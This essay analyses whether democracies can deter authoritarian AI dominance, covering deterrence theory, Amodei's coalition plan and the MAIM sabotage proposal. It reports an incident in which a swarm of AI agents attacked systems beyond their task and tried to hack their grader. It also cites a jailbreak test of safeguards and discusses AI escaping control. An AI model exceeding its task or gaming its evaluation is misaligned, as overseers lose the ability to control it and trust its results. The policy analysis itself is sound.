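# Could democracies deter authoritarian states from using AI to gain decisive power?

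## What would be deterred, and how deterrence works

Deterrence means persuading a state not to act by making it expect that the act will fail or leave it worse off. Strategists developed most of the theory during the Cold War, with invasion and nuclear attack in mind. Some writers on AI now want to apply it to authoritarian consolidation, meaning an authoritarian government's use of AI to make its rule at home very hard to resist, to gain power over other states, or both. They usually mean China, and they look to the United States and its democratic allies to deter it.

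Their fear depends on AI becoming much more powerful than it is today. The most advanced stage forecast is superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody has yet built. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an early 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a nearer stage in which millions of copies of a model outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei has inside knowledge and a commercial stake in the policies he recommends.

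All such systems run on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state's influence used to rest on wealth and population, but that once AI agents can do the work of a skilled labour force, power will depend on how good a state's AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. Chips are also physical objects that a government can withhold or destroy, and most proposals for deterrence involve them.

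### Three acts that discussions run together

Authoritarian consolidation covers three acts, and a threat that would prevent one of them may do nothing about the others.

A government might use AI to attack or coerce another state, for instance by sending a drone army across a border or threatening to shut down a power grid. Deterrence theory developed around acts of this kind, which have a foreign victim and usually a moment when everyone can see that something has happened. But Amodei thinks a state might be able to take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate.

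A government might also build AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between "subnuclear dominance" and "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries in most contests, for example by suddenly wrecking their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage, would remove that fear. AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that give a rival its second-strike capability (nuclear forces able to survive a first attack and retaliate), or enable a missile defence that stopped whatever the rival launched.

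Building such a system does no immediate harm. The data centres that train it can also serve ordinary business, and for a long while the work looks much like what companies in democracies are doing. To deter it, a state would have to threaten a response to something that is not yet an act of aggression. The argument for doing so is that a state that waits may be too late. Amodei points out that each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead until nobody can catch up.

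Finally, a government might use AI to lock in its rule over its own people, whom no foreign state has promised to defend. Even if several states held powerful AI and kept one another in check, each could still repress its own population, an outcome Amodei likens to the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A regime that wanted only to survive could lock in its rule without giving its neighbours any reason to fight. Amodei most fears a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to remove at home and unbeatable abroad.

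### Why AI might change authoritarian rule

To repress a population, rulers have always needed other people to read letters, make arrests and, in the last resort, shoot. But a policeman can deliberately lose a file, a conscript can aim to miss, and a general who expects his troops to refuse may never give the order. Amodei argues that this dependence keeps today's autocracies from being more repressive, because there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be, and that an autocracy that used AI to enforce its orders would escape this constraint.

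He lists four tools. Swarms of millions or billions of fully autonomous armed drones, controlled by AI, could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. A government could use AI surveillance to break into computer systems, read the communications on them and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never openly said so. AI propaganda, delivered by personal agents that get to know a user over years, could shape people's opinions enough to keep them loyal under treatment that would otherwise make them rebel. Strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" could improve a government's diplomacy, military planning and economic policy, and show it how best to use the other tools.

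The drones and the surveillance are most relevant to the argument about enforcers, since they replace the people who might refuse orders. Propaganda works on the population instead, and strategic advice would help any government. Amodei grants that autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses in defending democracies, which makes it hard to base a prohibition on the tools themselves.

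It is uncertain how far the argument holds, because it is a projection from early cases: the drone war in Ukraine, which Amodei concedes is not yet fully autonomous, and China's surveillance of the Uyghurs. A ruler would also still depend on some people to command the drones and keep the data centres running. That number could be very small, though, and Amodei worries that autonomous weapons could let a handful of people operate an army without anyone else's cooperation. A ruler in that position would still have to fear a palace coup, but would have much less reason to fear that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

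### Threats, promises and lines

Military planners tend to study what an enemy can do, but Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that deterrence is about changing what an enemy intends to do. The political scientist Glenn Snyder similarly distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces its capability to do harm, as Yamashita describes in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. By this standard, a state deters a rival only if the prospect of having its data centre wrecked keeps the rival from starting, and actually wrecking the data centre does not count as deterrence.

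Snyder also separated two ways of influencing intentions. Deterrence by denial makes aggression unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response, which may be unrelated to the place or target of the aggression. Hardening a power grid so that a cyberattack would fail is denial, and threatening to cut the attacker out of world trade is punishment. According to Yamashita, punishment can do more damage than denial, but the defender is less likely to carry it out, especially when the aggressor can hit back, whereas the aggressor can count on meeting denial. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, cites Snyder's explanation that an aggressor can see the forces that would deny it success but has to guess at the defender's intentions to estimate the punishment.

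Credibility is the degree to which the target believes that the defender will do what it has threatened. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Protecting France is a case of extended deterrence, in which a state promises to deter attacks on its allies as well as on itself. Such a promise is harder to make credible because everyone can see that the protector might prefer to stay out when the moment comes. Schelling's remedy was for the protector to give up the option of staying out, much as a commander gives up retreat by burning the bridge behind his own army. Stationing troops on an ally's border has this effect, because an invader would have to kill them and their government could then hardly stand aside. It is difficult to think of an equivalent for the citizens of a repressive state,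 because their own government is the aggressor and controls the territory.

A threat also needs a red line, a limit that triggers the response when crossed. Borders work well because both sides can see them. Without such a line, an adversary can use what Schelling called salami tactics. His example was a child told not to go in the water, who sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems worth a quarrel until he is swimming out of sight. AI is suited to these tactics because models improve gradually, and data centres and camera networks expand piece by piece. A government can therefore get a long way without taking a step that would justify a grave response.

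Schelling coined the term "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary do something, which includes stopping what it is already doing. Compellence demands more of the threatening side than deterrence does. That side has to move first, set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough, whereas a state that is deterring an adversary can wait. Much of what people call deterrence in the AI debate is compellence, or close to it. China is already developing advanced AI and using it to watch its population. Anyone demanding that it stop either would have to specify how far it must cut back, which is not necessary when warning it against an invasion. Of the three acts, only an attack on another state fits the classic pattern of deterrence well.

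Lastly, a threat deters only when it comes with a promise of restraint if the adversary complies. Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" works only alongside the assurance "And if you stop I won't." An adversary that expects to be punished either way has a strong reason to hurry.

### When a threat is strong enough

A little algebra shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose a state is considering one of the three acts. Let G be what it gains if the act succeeds, and C what it loses if the defender carries out the threat and the threat works. Let q be the probability of that, as the state itself estimates it. Let S be what the state expects to lose by holding back. Acting is then worth (1 − q)G − qC on average, and holding back is worth −S. The threat deters only if acting looks no better than holding back:

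(1 − q)G − qC ≤ −S

which rearranges to

q ≥ (G + S) / (G + C)

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and it is not clear that anyone could.

| Gain (G) | Cost (C) | Loss from holding back (S) | Smallest q that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | none |

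If the state would gain 100 if the threat fails, lose 50 if it works, and lose nothing by waiting, it holds back when it sees at least a two-in-three chance that the threat will work. If the prize is ten times as large, the required chance rises to about 95%. A threat that the state thinks has a 90% chance of working would therefore deter it from pursuing the smaller prize but not the larger one. This is one reason to expect that an attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be harder to deter than an ordinary land grab.

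The political scientist Alexander George proposed a similar formula, which Yamashita reproduces as p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C and R are the aggressor's costs and risks, and B is its benefit. If S is zero and George's C and R are treated as a single cost, the two conditions differ only when the two sides of the formula are equal. S matters because leaders compare an act with their other options. According to *What Deters and Why*, states often dismiss threats because the alternatives to aggression look worse. Soviet leaders in 1979 were so afraid of losing a client state in Afghanistan that they played down the risks of invading it.

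Once S exceeds C, no threat works, because the state would rather fail and be punished than hold back. In the last row of the table, q would have to be 1.07, and no probability is greater than 1. Punishment alone therefore cannot deter a government that expects ruin from falling behind in AI. Harsher punishment helps only up to a point, since a threat of nuclear war over a data centre has an enormous C but very probably a tiny q. The other option is to reduce S by convincing the government that holding back won't leave it at its rivals' mercy.

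The size of S depends on what leaders believe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a state that expected a rival to gain such an advantage might accept a real danger of nuclear war to prevent it, and they cite American behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. They also suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. If so, S is modest now and could jump when the evidence becomes hard to dismiss, which is also when deterrence would matter most.

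If anything, the condition makes deterrence by punishment look easier than it is, because it assumes that a threat that works also takes away the gain. If the state keeps its gain and only suffers a penalty, the requirement becomes q ≥ (G + S) / C, and with a gain of 100 and a cost of 50, no probability is high enough. Sanctions would be such a penalty if the government had already obtained a decisive strategic advantage. To deter a state from seeking that advantage, at least, others must threaten to make the attempt fail as well as to punish it.

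### Who leads, and the four positions

As of December 2026, the United States leads in AI. The strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Amodei ranked China second at the start of the year and thought it was the country most likely to overtake the United States. In May, Anthropic described America and its allies as competing from "a position of great strength" and urged them not to squander it. For now, the democracies are deciding what to do with their advantage, although analysts disagree about how large or useful it is.

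There are four main positions on what democracies should do. Amodei wants them to hold a lead in AI by refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres, and by forming a coalition strong enough in AI to contain autocracies. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats of sabotage. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disable the project. The political scientist James Fearon thinks existing deterrence is sturdier than feared because, as Rendall and colleagues summarise his view, countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues argue for mutual restraint, in which the United States and China avoid a race and cooperate on making AI safe.

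The four positions affect different terms of the inequality. A coalition that keeps its lead lowers q, the chance that a rival's bid succeeds, but it also raises S, because a state that others are deliberately holding back has more to fear from staying behind. Sabotage is also meant to lower q, and it has to work before the project succeeds. Nuclear retaliation makes C enormous for an attack on a nuclear power or its allies, but it has almost no bearing on what a government does to its own citizens. Only restraint is meant to lower S, and it can do so only if each side believes that the other is holding back too.

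## The case for a lead held by a coalition of democracies

In October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente" to get ahead of their adversaries in AI. The coalition would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its own supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The advantage would be in what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of fast, expert copies of a model. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes and attacks the proposal in *The Hopium Wars*.

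Leopold Aschenbrenner made a blunter case the same year in *The free world must prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects whoever leads on superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and concludes that the leader should be an alliance of democracies. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper of May 2026, said the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described a coalition whose members would cooperate in six areas, including chips and employment policy.

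Anthropic sells frontier models and lobbies for export controls, which keep chips from its Chinese competitors. In July 2026 it called for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were rapidly catching up by copying American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It therefore stands to gain if governments accept its argument. But people with no models to sell have reached similar conclusions. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, considers China getting ahead to be America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

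### How a lead would deter

In January, Amodei called chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He compared selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings. A country short of chips can train fewer models and run fewer copies of them. Its researchers also find better training methods more slowly, because they need chips to run experiments. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in compute to lead to an advantage in algorithms.

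Withholding chips achieves less if a rival can get the results of American research another way. One way is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Another is theft, and Aschenbrenner thought American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the key methods, or even a finished model. So the advocates of a lead also want a crackdown on distillation and much better security at the companies.

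Members would then turn the lead into military strength. Anthropic expects this to happen fast, since a government could deploy a new ability to pick targets or find software flaws within weeks. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition roughly matched the Iraqi army in numbers and beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive because military technology would advance so quickly.

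The coalition's overwhelming superiority won the Gulf War but did not prevent it. Iraq had months to watch the coalition assemble and still did not withdraw from Kuwait, probably in part because its leaders did not understand how far behind they were. An adversary that expected such a defeat would have little reason to attack, but it would find a lead in AI even harder to judge than a lead in tanks and aircraft.

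The remaining steps are political. Amodei wants the coalition to attract the rest of the world by steadily increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion. Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear that the United States would win, and then offer China and other adversaries a deal. If they accepted rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs.

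He doubts that a deal made earlier would hold. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building more would have gained a cheat little. With AI, a cheat could gain decisive power if a lead of a few months were enough to secure it. Anthropic is more open to early talks and supports discussing safety with Chinese experts, but it too thinks the prospects are best when the United States is far ahead.

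### The six parts of the coalition

Amodei's June 2026 proposal is the most detailed version of the plan. Most of its parts fit the categories of deterrence theory if we add reward as a third way to change what a government wants to do. Amodei does not sort them by how they would influence other states.

| Part | What members would do | Main influence on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, and withhold them from adversaries | Denial |
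| AI's risks | Adopt compatible safety rules and work together against misuse, such as terrorists building biological weapons | Reward: lighter burdens on companies |
| AI's benefits | Spread the economic gains, for instance by aligning how they approve new drugs | Reward |
| Mutual defence | Defend each other with AI, including drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence | Denial, with some capacity to punish |
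| Repression | Reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it | A condition for receiving the rewards |
| Macroeconomics | Coordinate economic support if AI causes a crisis of employment | Reward |

The plan relies mainly on denial and reward, which is consistent with the earlier point that punishment alone cannot deter a state that would keep a decisive gain. Amodei does not say what the members would do to an aggressor after an attack, although a coalition with many drones could presumably retaliate.

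The nearest thing to a punishment is exclusion, but cutting off a state's chips hurts it only if it was getting them. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants those restrictions tightened whatever China does next. A penalty already in force cannot deter a new offence unless the coalition would lift it in return for good behaviour. The plan does offer this, since a country that meets the coalition's standards can join. But those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so China could not get the chips merely by not attacking its neighbours.

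Withholding chips is closer to what Snyder called defence than to deterrence. It deters only if it also persuades the rival that a bid for dominance would fail and is not worth the expense. China has not been persuaded so far. Anthropic itself notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. This might not matter for the coalition's purposes, since a rival that tries and fails is also contained, but it makes the competition more dangerous because a rival that is still trying may look for other ways to close the gap.

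The coalition would most resemble an ordinary alliance in its mutual defence. Most democracies do not build frontier models, and a democracy that doesn't could not match a Chinese drone force on its own. If a stronger member supplied it with AI in advance, it could resist an attack without waiting for its protector to decide whether to intervene. That would ease the credibility problem of extended deterrence, but the protector would have to hand over some of its most valuable technology.

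### Why equal strength might not be enough

None of this explains why democracies need to be ahead. If the danger is an attack, being level might be enough, or even being somewhat behind with good defences. Drones can shoot down drones, and people might learn to resist propaganda.

Amodei replies that such defences will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. A country without it could not design drones as good as the attacker's or build as many, and the attacker would always find the holes in its cyberdefences first. In June he gave the example of a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. A nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War.

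Cybersecurity offers some evidence for Amodei's view that having a powerful model early is valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and link them into an attack. According to Anthropic, the model helped the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before developers fixed the flaws. But the Firefox repairs also show that a strong model can help defenders a great deal, and Amodei is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks than against biological ones. A "comparably powerful" model may therefore be somewhat weaker than the attacker's, and how much weaker will vary from one kind of weapon to another.

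Even so, Amodei's reply shows only that democracies need parity. The case for a lead depends on his further claim that parity may not last, because self-improving AI could let one side pull far ahead. By September 2026 he believed that self-improvement had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

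A runaway lead can mean that the leader gets further ahead in time, or that the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability. Suppose both sides follow the same path and one is six months ahead. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable. A small accident of timing, such as one side finding a better training method in March and the other in September, could then upset the military balance.

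For the lead to grow in months as well, the follower must take longer than the leader did to make the same progress. That could happen if the follower had fewer chips, or if the leader kept its best models to itself and used them for research. The advocates therefore treat chip controls and self-improvement as parts of one argument. Self-improvement makes a given lead more valuable, and the shortage of chips stops the follower from speeding up at the same rate.

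Copying can narrow a lead, because the follower benefits from the leader's progress. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to their developers' talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. In the summer of 2026, when Amodei says self-improvement took hold, his company was warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap, and at the end of the year the best Chinese models were still only some months behind. So far, AI progress has sped up without giving anyone a runaway lead. That could change if self-improvement becomes more automatic, but for now the main premise of the position is still a forecast.

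Advocates of a coalition lead also disagree about whether one side could conclusively win. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months' lead could be decisive if progress were fast enough. A successful coalition would then itself hold a decisive strategic advantage, and would need deterrence only until it gained that advantage. Anthropic warns against calling the competition a race, because there may be no point at which one side has conclusively won. In that case, the coalition would have to maintain its lead for decades, more like the containment of the Soviet Union.

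### What a lead adds to parity

The value of a lead depends on which act democracies want to deter. Against an ordinary attack, a lead adds a margin of safety, because two sides that are level today cannot be sure of being level next year, and a state that is ahead can safely misjudge its rival by a few months. A lead also helps the coalition protect members that have no frontier AI of their own. But if parity were stable, and both sides knew it, parity should deter an attack about as well as past military balances have.

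A lead matters more against a bid for decisive strategic advantage. At parity, such a bid has a reasonable chance of success, because whichever side starts improving faster might pull away from the other. A rival two years behind would have to catch up before it could pull ahead, and the leader would have better AI the whole time. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never says what the lead would be in, or how a better model would lead to military dominance when drones also require factories, minerals and trained soldiers. This objection applies to Chinese and American leads alike, because if AI turns into power only slowly, a Chinese lead is less threatening and an American lead is a weaker deterrent.

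A lead does little to stop authoritarian governments from repressing their own people. In January Amodei wrote that a coalition with predominance in powerful AI could limit autocracies' totalitarian abuses, but he said little about how. His own argument about comparable power suggests a difficulty. A government's ability to repress its people depends on the gap between its AI and theirs, and ordinary citizens have no powerful AI. A regime two years behind the United States would still be far ahead of its own dissidents. According to Anthropic, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications in Xinjiang, without leading the world in AI. The lead could still deprive such a government of chips, make its tools cruder and keep it from spreading its methods by conquest.

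Finally, a lead might allow more time for safety. If two rivals are nearly level, each has a reason to release models before testing them properly. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for caution, whereas one with a two-year lead could give up some of it, for example by delaying six months at a dangerous stage. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

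Those figures are good evidence that Chinese models had weaker safeguards against misuse, but weaker evidence that democracies would use a lead to be careful, since a commercial race among American companies could also use up the extra time.

### Slowing down within the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that democracies use their lead in this way. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The acceleration alarmed him, as did an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable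 swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

The idea already had support inside the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei now proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

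The older position still limits the second step. Amodei argues that democracies should slow down only by as much as their companies lead authoritarian projects, chiefly Chinese ones. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his reason: if they slow down by more, the Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk." Those projects would then run the risks that the Americans had slowed down to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily. To keep the lead from shrinking in the meantime, Amodei again recommends withholding chips, stopping unauthorised distillation and improving security.

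Under this rule, slowing down can gain democracies no more time than the length of their lead, unless China slows too. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their speed while China keeps its pace. They lose half a month of lead every month, so the lead is gone after a year. In that year they make six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained them six extra months. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, the range Anthropic had given as a target in May. At the end of 2026 their lead was only some months.

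The calculation changes if China slows down too. If it dropped to three-quarters of its former speed while democracies went at half of theirs, a six-month lead would last two years and give democracies an extra year. China might slow down even without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because American companies would have less capable models. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, they would have less to copy. Democracies could then slow down somewhat more than Amodei's rule suggests without falling behind, although nobody knows by how much.

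His third step is therefore important to the plan, but it got a poor start. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed his call as "fearmongering" and that President Trump indicated he was not interested. They think Beijing was partly reacting to the prospect of US economic containment, and that it may reconsider if Chinese companies see catastrophic risks in their own models. They also warn that methods for verifying a slowdown are at an early stage. Some critics thought even the limited version too generous, including Leavy (2026), who called it a gift to China.

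Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that, if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond the coalition. Amodei largely agrees about the scale of the problem and therefore wants global coordination. But he wants democracies to coordinate among themselves without waiting for it, and he is unwilling to give up the chip controls to get it.

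He kept to that view in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argued that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety without loosening export controls. He welcomed a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which the White House had taken steps to set up. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a pace for the frontier as a whole, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

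In January, Amodei gave AI self-improvement as the reason democracies had to stay ahead. By November, he wanted legal speed limits to stop companies from letting the process run freely. A coalition that obeyed such limits would give up the quickest route to a runaway lead, and would need its existing lead mainly as protection against a rival that accepted no limit. This position is more defensive than his earlier one, and Beijing could accept it more easily. But the lead would no longer give enough protection if China got close to full self-improvement while democracies were holding back. Under his rule, democracies would then speed up again.

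### Sovereignty, hegemony and regime change

Tegmark reports that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". If Chinese leaders see it that way, they will expect to lose a great deal by staying behind and will find the coalition harder to accept than its supporters intend.

Amodei wrote in June that the coalition would consist of sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". It would begin with democracies, gradually admit less naturally aligned countries that were willing to meet its standards, and ideally include the whole world. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations with China and does not want to harm the interests of the Chinese people. Aschenbrenner would go further and promise China's government that nobody would interfere in its affairs. None of the three proposes to overthrow a government by force.

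These assurances do not all cover the same states. Amodei's promise of sovereignty applies to the coalition's members, and even they must reject AI-powered repression. For regimes that remain committed to repression, his stated aim is to "contain and outcompete" them. His January essay went further, giving high priority to helping democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". It also raised the possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, though he presented this as a stronger version of his view and did not fully commit to it. But a Chinese official who read both essays could reasonably conclude that the coalition hoped to outlast the Communist Party, and perhaps to help end its rule.

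Accusing the June proposal of seeking regime change goes too far, but the charge of hegemony is harder to rebut. A coalition that seeks predominance in the most important military technology, and sets the standards for sharing it, would have power over outsiders whatever its intentions. Open membership reduces this problem only for governments that could meet the standards without losing power, which excludes those that depend on surveillance to stay in office.

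The advocates have also not settled whether a coalition should reassure authoritarian governments about their borders or try to change how they rule, and each aim would undermine the other. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference might reassure Beijing, but it would leave the Chinese population exposed to whatever abuses its government committed with AI. Amodei wants to limit such abuses, and a coalition with that aim cannot honestly promise noninterference.

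Reassurance matters because a rival that expects to lose too much by holding back might act while it is still strong enough to do so. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 100 and a penalty of 50, a lead that made failure 90% likely would deter a government as long as it expected to lose no more than 35 by holding back. If it expected to lose 40, it would try for the prize anyway. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

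Aschenbrenner accepts that a state that is falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the lead becomes irreversible, and his deal is partly meant to prevent such a last-ditch attack. But he would offer the deal only once the United States was clearly going to win, and a government that expected to lose might attack before then.

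## The case for threatening to disable a rival's AI project

Aschenbrenner worries that rivals will be tempted to attack the data centres of the country leading in AI. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a scheme of sabotage threats based on this temptation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

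### How the threat would work

A superintelligence project threatens other states whether or not the state running it keeps control of the AI. If it keeps control, it might overwhelm them, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to the conquistadors overwhelming the Aztecs. If it loses control, the AI might endanger everyone, including that state's allies. A rival that waits therefore risks its survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to act before the project is finished. Promises would not reassure the rival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

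Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter full recursive self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They distinguish this from current practice, where AI assists human researchers. A recursion could produce a runaway lead and would leave people with little oversight of what the AI was building.

States would respond in increasingly severe steps. They would first spy on the rival to learn what it is doing. Covert sabotage of a model's training would follow, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres. The most severe step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone dies.

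Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this kind of deterrence already exists between the great powers, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

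Without an agreed structure, states might attack out of panic or on bad intelligence, so much of the proposal aims to make their behaviour more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They would avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could eventually support a formal agreement.

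The proposal combines a prediction that states will sabotage dangerous AI projects with a recommendation that they leave their own projects open to sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still want their own state to protect its data centres from attack.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They conclude that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. The table adapts their list and adds the difference in purpose between MAIM and nuclear deterrence.

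| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the response | To punish an attack after it happens | To stop a project before it succeeds |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | Work on AI that might later bring dominance |
| Warning | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Rivals must judge progress inside data centres |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy | Easy after a missile strike, often hard after covert sabotage |
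| Surviving a first blow | Protected forces can still retaliate | Unclear whether a state could still respond to a rival with advanced AI |
| Effect | Near-certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |
| Loss of control | Weapons are inert until someone launches them | An AI might escape control by itself |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have discussed any |

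Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when its purpose is to pre-empt. A state that expects to lose its project has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who was responsible. They are right that this kind of deterrence doesn't depend on attribution, but pre-emption has to be more reliable than retaliation. A nuclear power can deter an attacker even if only a few of its warheads would get through, while a saboteur that disables most of an AI project may fail completely if the remaining part can finish the work.

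Timing is also harder under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. After a nuclear attack, a country with missiles on submarines can take time to establish what happened because it will still be able to retaliate later. A state relying on MAIM has to act after the rival's project has become threatening enough to justify an attack, but before the AI is strong enough to protect its owner. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack altogether. This gives the state building the AI a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

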